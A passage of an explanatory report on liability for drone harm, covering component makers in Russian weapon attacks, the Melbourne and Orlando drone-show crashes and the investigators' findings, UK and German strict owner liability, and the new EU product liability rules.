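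Other technology companies have made a fuller defense in Dallas, where Ukrainian victims are suing the chipmakers Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel and the distributor Mouser over components in Russian weapons. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case at a hearing in May, according to Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. The Texas Lawbook quotes their argument that Russian munitions contain chips from many manufacturers, and that Russia could buy them legally before 2022. The companies add that export-control law gives private individuals no right to sue, and that Texas law does not make them liable for failing to protect people from crimes committed by others. The Texas Lawbook also reports the claimants' reply that government agencies, forensic investigations and the press had given the companies extensive warning.

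### An Nvidia computer in the wreckage

Investigators can identify the maker of a recovered part beyond doubt and still learn little about whether the maker did anything wrong. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, but no radio antenna in the wreckage of this and similar attacks, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. They concluded that the operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had then chosen the exact target.

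The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the code that determined which objects the drone would attack. The code is good evidence about the people who programmed the drone, but it doesn't show who bought the computer, how many resellers handled it, or what Nvidia knew about any of them. The component-maker rule would not help the victims' families much, since the computer apparently worked as designed and there is no sign that Nvidia helped fit it into a weapon. The families would need evidence about how Nvidia sold the computer, which is more likely to be in sales records than in the wreckage.

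Middlemen can be easier to hold responsible, if investigators find them. The Justice Department's *New York Man Pleads Guilty* reports that a man named Grigorev admitted conspiring to supply Russia with American electronics, knowing that this broke export controls.

### Should the supplier pay instead?

Businesses buy radio bridges and small computers for lawful purposes, and a manufacturer usually cannot tell which unit will end up with an army. If it had to pay for every deliberate misuse, lawful customers would pay higher prices or lose access to the product. The attacker's choice to kill someone also seems a much more important cause of the death than the sale of an antenna.

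This argument is weaker when the supplier knows that a particular distributor is passing its products to the wrong people. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It declined to hold gunmakers generally responsible for shootings with illegally obtained guns, but left open a claim against a manufacturer that keeps selling to distributors it knows, or has reason to know, regularly supply the illegal market.

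The Ubiquiti claimants have tried to bring their case within that exception. They name a Czech distributor, Discomp, and allege that Ubiquiti was still working with it in July 2026, six months after Hunterbrook's *Ubiquiti* publicly linked Ubiquiti's products to the Russian military. Hunterbrook had an interest in the matter, since it disclosed market positions and an affiliate was talking to law firms about possible lawsuits for Ukrainians. More importantly, four of the five attacks happened before the article appeared, so for those the claimants must show what Ubiquiti knew from earlier evidence, such as its own shipments and server records.

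The aiding-and-abetting claims are harder. In 2025 the US Supreme Court rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gunmakers, partly because Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the gunmakers had helped with. The Ukrainians do identify specific shipments, but proving that Ubiquiti broke an export ban would not be enough. They also have to connect its knowledge and assistance to attacks on civilians.

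The claimants argue more convincingly that Ubiquiti could have stopped supplying a suspect distributor, since this required no new technology. Their proposal for a kill switch is less straightforward. They cite SpaceX, which worked with Ukraine to create a whitelist of authorised Starlink terminals. Ukrainian officials said within days that the terminals Russian troops were using had stopped working, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. But a Starlink terminal needs SpaceX's satellites for every connection, while two radio bridges can connect to each other without Ubiquiti. Ubiquiti would have had to deliver the kill switch in a software update, which a Russian unit could avoid by keeping its antennas offline. The claimants also allege that sending updates to Russia violated export controls, which makes it awkward for them to argue that Ubiquiti should have sent this one.

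If Ubiquiti loses, it could pay much more because the attackers are out of reach. Under joint and several liability, it might owe the whole award and have no realistic way to recover the Russian military's share. The claimants want Ukrainian law to govern how the loss is divided. Whatever rule applies, the attackers' absence is not evidence that Ubiquiti was careless.

The claimants must also connect Ubiquiti's products to their injuries, and they do not identify a particular antenna behind any of the five attacks. A Ukrainian officer told Hunterbrook that about 80 percent of the Russian radio bridges they had seen were Ubiquiti's. That makes it likely that a unit using a radio bridge had one of Ubiquiti's, but not that the unit needed it to carry out the attack. Ubiquiti's server records might help by showing which devices were near Kherson in September 2024. They would probably not show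 which unit had them, because the location is accurate only to the city, and they would omit any device that never requested an update.

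## Two drone-show crashes: Melbourne 2023 and Orlando 2024

Companies are hired to fly drone shows in front of crowds, so investigators of the Melbourne and Orlando crashes knew from the start who had been flying. They had to explain why a trained pilot had launched hundreds of drones that then collided, and determine whether better software would have helped the pilot prevent the collisions.

Before a drone show, the operator loads each drone with a list of timed positions and light colours. Each drone follows its list without reacting to the others, while the pilot supervises the whole swarm from a laptop. The Melbourne drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so their safety depended on each one being in the right place at the right time.

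### How the Melbourne operator lost 427 drones

On the evening of 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands as part of a sporting event at the nearby stadium. The Chinese company Damoda had made the drones and supplied the control software. Ten minutes later, 73 drones had returned. The other 427 were in the harbour because the wind was too strong for them, according to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025; RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft). The ATSB recorded no injuries.

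Damoda's wind limit for these drones was 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour. Thirteen minutes before the launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second at ground level with a handheld meter. The pilot pointed out that they had no reading from the height of the show, where the wind was likely to be stronger. The co-pilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The crew took no more readings. The co-pilot finished the checklist by asking how confident the pilot was, and the pilot answered "terrified", possibly as a joke.

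| Time | Wind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:17 | 7 m/s at ground level | Pilot tells the client that the show can go ahead |
| 18:30:15 | No reading yet from the drones | Pilot gives the launch command |
| About 18:30:25 | 8 m/s | Wind reaches Damoda's limit |
| About 18:30:35 | 9.9 m/s | 85 drones show errors on the laptop |
| 18:31:11 | About 8 m/s | Drones start moving out over the harbour |
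| Over the next 40 seconds or so | Rises to 18.5 m/s | Upper drones drop onto lower ones; pilot orders the swarm to hold position |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | Back near the limit | Laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

Damoda later examined the flight logs and found motors running at full power and drones tilting as far as 53 degrees. When the pilot ordered the drones to hold position, the motors could not provide enough lift, and most of the drones sank into the water. Divers recovered 236 of them.

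The ATSB had better evidence than is usual for a drone accident. The pilot had recorded the laptop's screen, as the operator's checklist required, and the microphone had picked up the crew's conversations. The operator gave this recording to Damoda, along with the logs from the laptop and from the drones that had not fallen in the water. Damoda had an interest in the outcome, and in its analysis it gave the opinion that testing the wind was the pilot's job.

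But the main finding did not depend on Damoda's account. An airport about 11 kilometres away had recorded gusts of 25 to 30 knots, or roughly 13 to 15 metres per second. Security cameras around the harbour showed the drones in the same positions as the laptop had, which ruled out a faked satellite signal. The screen recording contained no unexplained commands, so there was no sign that a hacker had taken control.

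### The reading that neither pilot knew about

The laptop displayed the wind speed in the top right corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither the pilot nor the co-pilot knew it was there. Damoda had added the feature in version 3 of its control software, which estimates the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and distance from their planned positions. The estimate requires at least one active drone, so the crew would have had to send one up first to check conditions at show height. But once the swarm was in the air, the reading reached the limit about 45 seconds before the drones started to leave the launch area.

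The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show then if they had known about the reading. People can be overconfident about what they would have done, and this crew had already launched with the wind close to the limit. Still, a wind speed above 8 would have been harder to misread than the errors on the screen, most of which showed only that drones were out of position.

It is less clear how many drones the crew could have saved. The swarm was hovering in ten stacked layers, and ordering all 500 drones to return to their launch positions would probably have caused many collisions. Not launching would have been much safer than stopping 20 seconds later.

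The operator had bought its first 500 drones in October 2022, and Damoda's Australian agent had trained the operator's pilots on the software. When version 3 of the software arrived with another batch of drones in April 2023, the pilots received no formal training on it. They learned it through practice flights and by asking Damoda about problems as they came up. Damoda also provided a document with installation instructions and some of the differences from the previous version.

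The operator had no process for checking that every pilot knew the new features. It required a proficiency check for a new type of aircraft but not for a major software update, so a pilot who had recently passed a check could fly for up to two years before the next. At least one of the company's other pilots did know about the wind reading.

In June 2023 the operator had added another precaution to its wind plan, the option of sending up a single drone to measure conditions in the show area. It attached the plan to the event paperwork but did not add the new step to the checklists that pilots used. Both pilots said they did not know the plan was attached, although one had prepared the paperwork and the other had approved it. The ATSB considered it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same conditions as the swarm, which would have shown the crew that they should cancel.

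The crew was also busy. The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to avoid a boat's mast, which someone familiar with the software could have done in about five minutes. The pilot also took on some of the co-pilot's work because the co-pilot was out of practice. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting for a decision, and the operator's new chief executive had come to watch. An alert is most useful in these conditions because a busy pilot is less likely to look for a number in the corner of a screen.

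Damoda's software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. It did use coloured boxes to show which drones needed attention, and when a command failed to reach the drones, it displayed a pop-up that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. Damoda already had a way to interrupt the pilot but did not use it for the wind.

### Is a missing warning the pilot's failing or the designer's?

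The pilot's failure to read the wind speed is evidence against both the operator and the manufacturer, Damoda. The operator let its pilots run a 500-drone show with software they had not fully learned. Damoda set a wind limit and wrote software that measured the wind, but relied on a busy pilot to compare the two numbers.

The ATSB classed the crew's failure to use the reading as a "contributing factor", but the missing alert only as an "other factor that increased risk". It reasoned that an alert would have had to make the crew aware of both the reading and the breach of the limit. It could not determine whether an alert would have done so, because none existed.

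That reasoning seems too cautious. A pop-up warning that the wind was above the limit would have worked even if the pilot had never noticed the number in the corner. The finding about the crew also depends on a guess that they would have stopped if they had been watching the number. A better argument for the ATSB's position is that 85 drones were already showing errors and the crew had not recognised a wind problem. They might have overlooked another message or dismissed it along with the rest.

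But the distinction does not favour Damoda over the operating company. The ATSB put the operator's lack of formal training in the same lesser category as the missing alert. All its contributing factors concern the wind or the crew's knowledge, decisions and workload. The findings are not meant to assign blame, and anyone who read these factors as a list of culprits would blame the pilots and clear both companies. The ATSB included both system knowledge and alerting in the title of its news release, *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025).

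A court would look at each company's conduct separately, asking whether a careful operator would have trained its pilots on version 3 and whether Damoda could reasonably have made the software safer. Damoda told investigators that an alert was technically possible. According to the safety-issue record that the ATSB (2025) opened with its report, Damoda released one on 20 April 2026, 33 months after the crash and nine months after the ATSB had recommended it. The new version displays pop-ups at three increasing wind speeds, and the pilot has to acknowledge them.

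In the United States, a claimant generally could not use a later improvement like this to prove that the earlier design was defective, but could use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputed that. Damoda's statement to the ATSB would make feasibility hard to dispute.

An alert also looks cheaper than training. If it cost $50,000 to develop and 100 operators used the software, each operator's share would be a one-time cost of $500. Every operator would have to train every new pilot to check the wind reading, and a trained pilot could still forget. Pilots would still need training, however, because a pilot who sees the alert has to know what to do with 500 drones in the air. A court could reasonably find both companies at fault and divide the loss between them.

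The manufacturer's responsibility is clearer if the operator had no way to learn about the problem. In November 2020, British police were flying a DJI drone over Poole when strong wind carried it out of sight and it hit a house. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1 Safety Recommendation Document* (2024) explains that one of the drone's two batteries had disconnected soon after take-off. This reduced the drone's maximum speed, but DJI's manual did not mention the restriction, so the police could not have learned about it there.

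The Poole pilot did receive a wind warning, but it was inadequate. When the wind exceeded DJI's limit, the app displayed "Fly with caution, strong wind" but did not tell the pilot to land. DJI appears to have used the same message for a lower level of wind, so a pilot who read it could not tell from it that the wind had exceeded the limit.

The AAIB asked DJI to change the message and add a sound, because a pilot who is watching the drone may not see a message on the controller. DJI replied that the drone was long out of production and that updating its outdated apps would be technically very challenging. The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate", since the app was still available and was the only practical way to warn pilots. DJI did not reply to the AAIB's recommendation about the manual.

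Damoda's alert should help even a pilot whose employer has not trained them well. The Melbourne operator now uses two approved pilots at every show, sends up individual drones to measure the wind, sets several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and limits interruptions before launch. It has also compiled a document describing every software feature its pilots could identify. The ATSB (2025) welcomed this document but said the operator still needed a process for telling pilots about future updates. In May 2026, the ATSB still listed that recommendation as open.

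### How a drone reached the crowd in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the Texas company Sky Elements flew a holiday show for the city of Orlando at Lake Eola. Its contract with the city required the drones to stay over the lake and away from the crowd, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New details emerge about Lake Eola drone show mishap*. Soon after take-off, several drones collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone weighing about a kilogram hit seven-year-old Alezander Edgerton in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery.

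The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the evidence reached investigators, who did not travel to the scene. Each drone had recorded its flight on a memory card. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, and their cards went to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. Police recovered one more, which also went to the NTSB. About five had probably fallen into the lake, and nobody recovered them.

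So Sky Elements, the company whose conduct was in question, had first access to nearly all the drones. It had also started to interpret the evidence, telling the NTSB that, according to the drones' logs, the show had been rotated by 7 degrees.

There are still reasons to trust this evidence. The rotation counted against Sky Elements, so the company had little reason to invent it. It would have been difficult to alter one card without contradicting the others, and investigators could compare the cards with video of the show. But they could not check the five missing drones in the same way, and the preliminary report does not identify which drone hit the boy. If it was the one the police recovered, its card could have reached investigators without passing through the operator.

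The NTSB named only Sky Elements and the FAA as parties to the investigation, not Uvify, the drones' manufacturer, or SPH Engineering, the Latvian company that developed the control software. Investigators may still have asked both companies for information. But Sky Elements had a formal role in establishing the facts, and the two companies, which might later dispute those facts with it in court, did not.

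### What changed between the early and final accounts

According to the preliminary account, about five drones would not accept their launch data before the show, so the pilot checked the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. After the crash, Sky Elements found that nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths and that the centre of the show was slightly out of place. News coverage focused on the file, as in FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

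The NTSB's final findings, released in September 2026, list the error in the show's position first. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of those findings, reports that someone had entered a centre point about 5 metres from the intended one. The software then assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off and collided. The software may match drones with starting points by their position on the ground, which would help explain the error. In a tightly packed grid, a shift of 5 metres could match a drone with a starting point meant for another.

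The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to spectators. A 7-degree turn moves a point 150 metres from the centre of rotation by about 18 metres.

When the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The other two may be the two that the crew removed before launch. If so, the incomplete update could not have caused a collision.

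The geofence setting on the laptop was also out of date. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The buffer was apparently the distance a drone could stray outside the planned show before the fence took effect, so the old setting would have let a drone travel 4 metres further towards the crowd.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the important settings. The second finding matters at least as much for preventing another crash, because anyone who enters coordinates by hand will eventually make a mistake. Sky Elements has since allowed more setup time, expanded its training, and required a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the settings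 before launch.

The probable cause also explains the collisions better than the injury. The misplaced centre led drones to hit one another, but the wrong heading and the old geofence setting brought those drones closer to the audience. With the correct heading, the same collisions would have happened further from the crowd, and perhaps only over water. A court deciding who should pay for the boy's injury would need to consider all three errors.

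The change in the account also matters to the companies because it moves attention from SPH Engineering to the pilot. An unsent file might have resulted from a fault in the software or the Wi-Fi, but a wrong centre point is a number that somebody entered.

SPH Engineering may still face a question similar to Damoda's. The pilot saw green for every drone about to launch, even though the show was in the wrong place. Green apparently meant only that a drone was ready to fly. If the software had access to the drones' positions on the ground and the show's coordinates, it could have compared them and warned the pilot about a 5-metre gap. It may have done so, in which case the pilot missed or ignored the warning. The laptop's records should help settle whether the software gave a warning.

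### The lawsuit over the boy's injuries

The day after the crash, the boy's mother, Adriana Edgerton, wrote on Facebook that the city and Sky Elements had "some explaining to do", Law & Crime reported. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* reports that she sued on 8 August 2025 in Orange County Circuit Court. Her lawsuit names the city and Sky Elements, and also the equipment companies Uvify (both its American and South Korean companies) and SPH Engineering.

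News 6's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city* reports that the mother accuses each defendant of negligence and wants a jury trial. DroneDJ (2025) gives more detail about her allegations. The pilot is not a defendant, but if he was an employee of Sky Elements, the company will normally be liable for his negligence.

| Defendant | Main allegation | Evidence the family needs | Likely holder |
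|---|---|---|---|
| City of Orlando | Failed to vet and supervise the operator, and authorised a risky show over a crowded park | Contract, safety plans, and what officials knew about the operator's earlier incidents | City and Sky Elements |
| Sky Elements | Relied on one pilot for 500 drones, with too few backups and inadequate kill-switch procedures and spotters | Laptop settings, memory cards, checklists and training records | Sky Elements; NTSB for the cards it received |
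| Uvify | Sold a defective design without reliable geofencing, backup position estimates or emergency shutdown | Log of the drone that hit the boy, design documents and test results | Uvify for the design; NTSB, police or Sky Elements for the log |
| SPH Engineering | Was negligent over the software that controlled the show | Program code, manuals, earlier customer complaints, and any warnings displayed that night | SPH Engineering; Sky Elements for the laptop |

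The case against Sky Elements looks the strongest, because the wrong settings came from its crew and the company had no formal system for catching them. Federal law keeps the NTSB's probable-cause finding out of the trial, but the family can use the investigators' factual reports and demand the company's records.

The Melbourne crash weakens the allegation about using a single pilot, because that show had two pilots and neither noticed the wind reading. A second person is more useful if they have a specific duty to check the settings, and Sky Elements had no second person with that duty.

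The kill-switch allegation depends on timing. After the collisions, the pilot decided that it was safer to let the remaining drones finish than to pause the show, and they landed without further trouble. To win on this point, the family would have to show that a faster shutdown could have stopped the drone that hit the boy. That drone's memory card could show how many seconds passed between the first collision and the impact. If only two or three seconds passed, no pilot could have reacted in time, and the family would need to argue that the drone should have shut itself down.

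That would be a claim against Uvify, and the same card would be important. If the drone crossed the geofence and its motors kept running, that would be good evidence that the geofence had failed. If the drone reached the boy without crossing the geofence, the more likely explanation is that Sky Elements had put it too close to the audience. Uvify could then argue that its drone had followed the settings it was given. The family could reply that a drone should detect a serious collision and stop its motors wherever it is, but they would need an expert to show that such a design was practical and would have prevented the injury.

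The claim against SPH Engineering is harder to assess. The company can argue that its software used the coordinates the operator entered. The family can answer that typing errors are predictable and that a careful developer would have the program check for them. The family would need to see how the program handled a misplaced centre, and whether SPH Engineering knew that other customers had made the same mistake. Most of that information is probably in Latvia, and before handing it over, SPH Engineering might argue that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over the company. Uvify's South Korean company could raise the same objection.

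The city's records should be easier to get, because Florida has broad public-records laws. The contract will probably help both sides, because it required Sky Elements to keep its drones over the lake. The city can use that requirement to show that it thought about the crowd's safety, but it also shows that the city recognised the danger, so a jury might ask what the city did to make sure Sky Elements complied. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the family also accuses the city of hiring a company with a history of incidents. That claim depends on how serious the incidents were and whether the officials who chose Sky Elements knew about them.

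How a jury divides responsibility could determine how much the family receives, because Florida has abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases. Suppose a jury awards 5 million dollars and assigns 80 percent to Sky Elements, 10 percent to SPH Engineering and 5 percent each to Uvify and the city. If Sky Elements and its insurer could pay only 1 million of its 4 million share, the family would not receive the other 3 million.

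The city's share would be $250,000, but at the time of the crash Florida law limited such payments to $200,000 per person unless the state legislature approved more. The family therefore has a financial reason to pursue Uvify and SPH Engineering, even if the operator was mostly to blame. Both companies have an equally strong reason to blame the pilot.

No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026. Edgerton sued 13 months before the NTSB released its final findings, when the unsent file was still a prominent part of the explanation. She may now want to add the missing second check to her claim against Sky Elements, and to ask SPH Engineering why its software let the show start 5 metres from its correct position.

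## Strict liability for operators and the EU's new product liability rules

In Orlando, the Edgerton family has to prove that at least one defendant was careless or sold a defective product. If the drone had hit the boy in England, the family could have claimed against the drone's owner by showing only that the drone had injured him. The memory cards and laptop settings would have mattered mainly to the owner, who would have needed them to recover money from the other companies.

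### Making the owner pay without proof of fault

Section 76(2) of the UK's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for harm that the aircraft, or anything falling from it, causes to people or property on the ground. Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties*, explain that the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The owner is liable whether a person or a program was flying, and whether or not the developers made mistakes in training the program. They had little doubt that a drone counts as an aircraft, though they knew of no court decision on that question.

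In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK*, Leloudas and Bulut describe this liability as almost absolute. It has no upper limit, and the owner has to pay even if a hacker took control of the drone. The only defence is that the victim's carelessness contributed to the harm, which normally reduces the award but does not cancel it.

The rule does not cover collisions in the air, so a helicopter crew like the one in New York would still have to prove negligence. It makes the owner liable, who may not be the operator. A company that hires a drone without a pilot takes over the owner's liability only if the hire lasts more than 14 days. UK drone registration identifies the operator, so a victim may have to find out from the operator who the owner is.

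German law places a similar duty on the aircraft's keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that uses it for their own benefit, pays for its upkeep and controls its use. A company that leases an aircraft long-term can therefore be its keeper. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the keeper must pay even if lightning brought the drone down. In return, German law limits compensation for injury to 600,000 euros, or 36,000 euros a year, and the victim generally has three months to notify the keeper. A victim with larger losses can claim the rest under the Civil Code, which sets no limit but requires proof of fault.

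The owner or keeper does not always bear the final cost. Section 76 entitles an owner who was not at fault to reimbursement from anyone else who is legally liable for the damage. German law generally lets people who share liability claim contributions from one another. This shifts the work of proving what went wrong from the victim to the owner, who usually has the controller, the contracts with suppliers and an insurer.

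None of this helps a victim who can't find the owner. Ramirez's *When a drone fails in U-space* cites the drone sightings that closed Gatwick Airport in December 2018 and disrupted more than 140,000 passengers. Nobody identified an operator. Even if someone had, section 76 would probably not have covered the airlines' lost income, because no drone had damaged their property.

### When the owner cannot control the software

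Hartmann and colleagues object that this system is harsh on the operator of an autonomous drone. An operator who cannot override the obstacle-avoidance software depends entirely on the companies that made the drone and the software. Those companies have less reason to improve their products if someone else pays for the accidents.

Leloudas and Bulut add that the owner's contract with the supplier may defeat its claim for reimbursement. Suppose an inspection company pays a cyclist £400,000 after its drone's avoidance software fails, and its contract caps the software provider's liability at the £20,000 licence fee. If a court upholds that cap, the company or its insurer bears the other £380,000.

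They argue that this matters more as product failures become the main cause of accidents. Of 54 UK drone incidents in the AAIB's 2024 review, 14 involved a failed system or component and 12 a lost data link, together 48 percent. Another 24 were losses of control, which can result from a fault or a pilot's mistake. The figures do not quite prove the argument, because some of the 12 links may have been lost to radio interference or because the pilot flew behind a building, without any defect in the product. But some of the losses of control may have started with a fault.

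The case for keeping the rule is that an injured passer-by needs one clear defendant. The passer-by did not choose the software and may not know which company wrote it. The owner decided to fly and can buy insurance. Insurers can also put some pressure on manufacturers by charging more to cover drones that crash often. Hartmann and colleagues found that insurers were still willing to cover commercial operators.

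This is a good reason to make the owner pay first, but not to leave the owner with the whole cost of someone else's defect. Leloudas and Bulut accept that section 76 gives victims a simple way to get compensation, and the reforms they propose are to product liability. Britain's main product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software that a company supplies separately from a device. The EU has now rewritten its equivalent law.

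### What the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that date forward by one day. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products. The Directive does not make a drone's operator liable, but it leaves national rules such as German keeper liability in place.

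The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble, include software that customers use over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. They exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who write a ground control program would therefore not be liable for its defects, but a drone company that built the program into its product would be.

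A component can be a physical part, a program or a "related service", which is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim against both the component maker and the product's manufacturer, but only if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its use. Simply making it possible for customers to connect another company's software does not count as agreement.

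When the manufacturer is outside the EU, as DJI and Damoda are, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stored and dispatched the product may be liable instead.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect results from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it is able to supply updates. In the Poole case, DJI told investigators that updating its old apps would be technically very challenging. Under the new rules, a court might have to decide whether a company in that position is still "able" to update its product.

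In a European claim, a safer new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A victim could therefore not rely on Damoda's new wind alert alone, but could still argue that people were entitled to expect an alert in the earlier software.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A company that turns camera drones into crop sprayers and sells them might meet this test. It would not be liable for a defect in a part its changes did not affect.

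### Getting the evidence, or doing without it

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. But a victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help when a flight log is in a format that only the manufacturer can read.

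The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.

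A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule applies to defendants, so a victim who sues only the drone manufacturer can't use it to obtain records that only the software provider has. This gives victims a reason to sue both. The Directive also does not require companies to keep records. If a company deleted its logs before anyone complained, it is unclear whether a court would treat that as a failure to disclose.

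Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable. If the Directive had applied to the hypothetical Florida award, the family could have collected the full $5 million from the drone's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer was liable. The manufacturer could not have reduced that amount by pointing to the pilot's mistakes.

A component maker avoids liability if it proves that the finished product was defective because of its design or instructions from the product's manufacturer. Any manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict that defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

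### Losses and countries that the new rules leave out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for work, or data used even partly for work. If a defective app ruined a freelance photographer's laptop, the photographer could claim for the laptop if they also used it privately, but not for the clients' photographs on it.

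The wholesaler whose AI assistant pays a forged invoice would recover nothing under these rules, because it is a company and has lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly notes that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for injuries, but not for money that an agent loses.

The EU considered a presumption of causation for victims of AI harm in a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission formally withdrew in October 2025. Leloudas and Bulut report that several governments thought national law was adequate, while businesses feared that another layer of liability would discourage investment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament is still divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules. A new law could be most useful for the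 financial losses that the product rules leave out.

Many countries were also late in adopting the product rules. In the late summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

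The delay matters because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive their country hasn't put into national law. Courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Someone injured in Austria may therefore have weaker rights at first than someone injured by the same product in Hungary. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to adopt the rules, but the rest of the UK does not.

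### An autonomous drone falls on a passer-by

Hartmann and colleagues use an example from a European research project on inspection drones to compare English and German law. A qualified operator has permission to fly an autonomous drone near a bridge. The drone's software can detect and avoid known fixed obstacles, but the drone hits the bridge, falls and seriously injures a passer-by.

Their study predates the Directive. To include the Directive in the comparison, suppose the drone went on sale in the EU in 2027, the operator owns it, and the passer-by's losses are 900,000 euros.

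| | English law, section 76 | German keeper liability | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Owner | Keeper | Manufacturer, and possibly the maker of a defective component |
| What the passer-by must prove | The drone caused the injury | The drone caused the injury | A defect caused the injury, with help from the presumptions |
| Compensation available | 900,000 euros | 600,000 euros | 900,000 euros |
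| Effect of ignoring a warning sign | Court may reduce the award | Court may reduce the award | Court may reduce the award |

In Germany, the passer-by would need another claim for the remaining 300,000 euros. Proving that the keeper was careless would be hard, since the operator was qualified and had permission, and nobody was steering. Proving this would be easier if the keeper had, for example, failed to charge the battery. Otherwise the passer-by would probably do better to claim against the manufacturer.

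That claim looks fairly strong. The manufacturer sold the drone as able to avoid known fixed obstacles, and the drone hit a bridge, so a court might well find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The manufacturer could try to rebut this by showing that the operator had loaded an old map or flown in too much wind. The flight log would be important evidence on both points, and the court could order the manufacturer to explain any part that only the manufacturer could decode.

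If another company wrote the avoidance software, the passer-by could sue that company as a component maker. The company might answer that its software was sound and that the manufacturer had mounted the camera where a landing leg blocked its view. That would be a defect in the drone's design, so the software company would have a defence and the manufacturer would remain liable.

The Directive may also help a keeper that has already paid. It allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over the victim's rights, as insurers often do after paying. Where national law permits this, the keeper's insurer could use the same presumptions against the manufacturer. The manufacturer may still be able to rely on a limit on liability in its contract with the keeper, but this is less certain. The Directive prohibits such limits against the injured person, but does not mention an insurer that has taken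 that person's place.

### Drone traffic services

An autonomous drone may also depend on a company that manages drone traffic. In U-space, the EU's drone traffic system, certified providers authorise flights and tell operators about other traffic. Ramirez, a Spanish aviation lawyer, points out that the U-space regulation only requires these providers to have arrangements for allocating liability and leaves the details to contracts. An operator that needs access to the airspace may have to accept the provider's terms.

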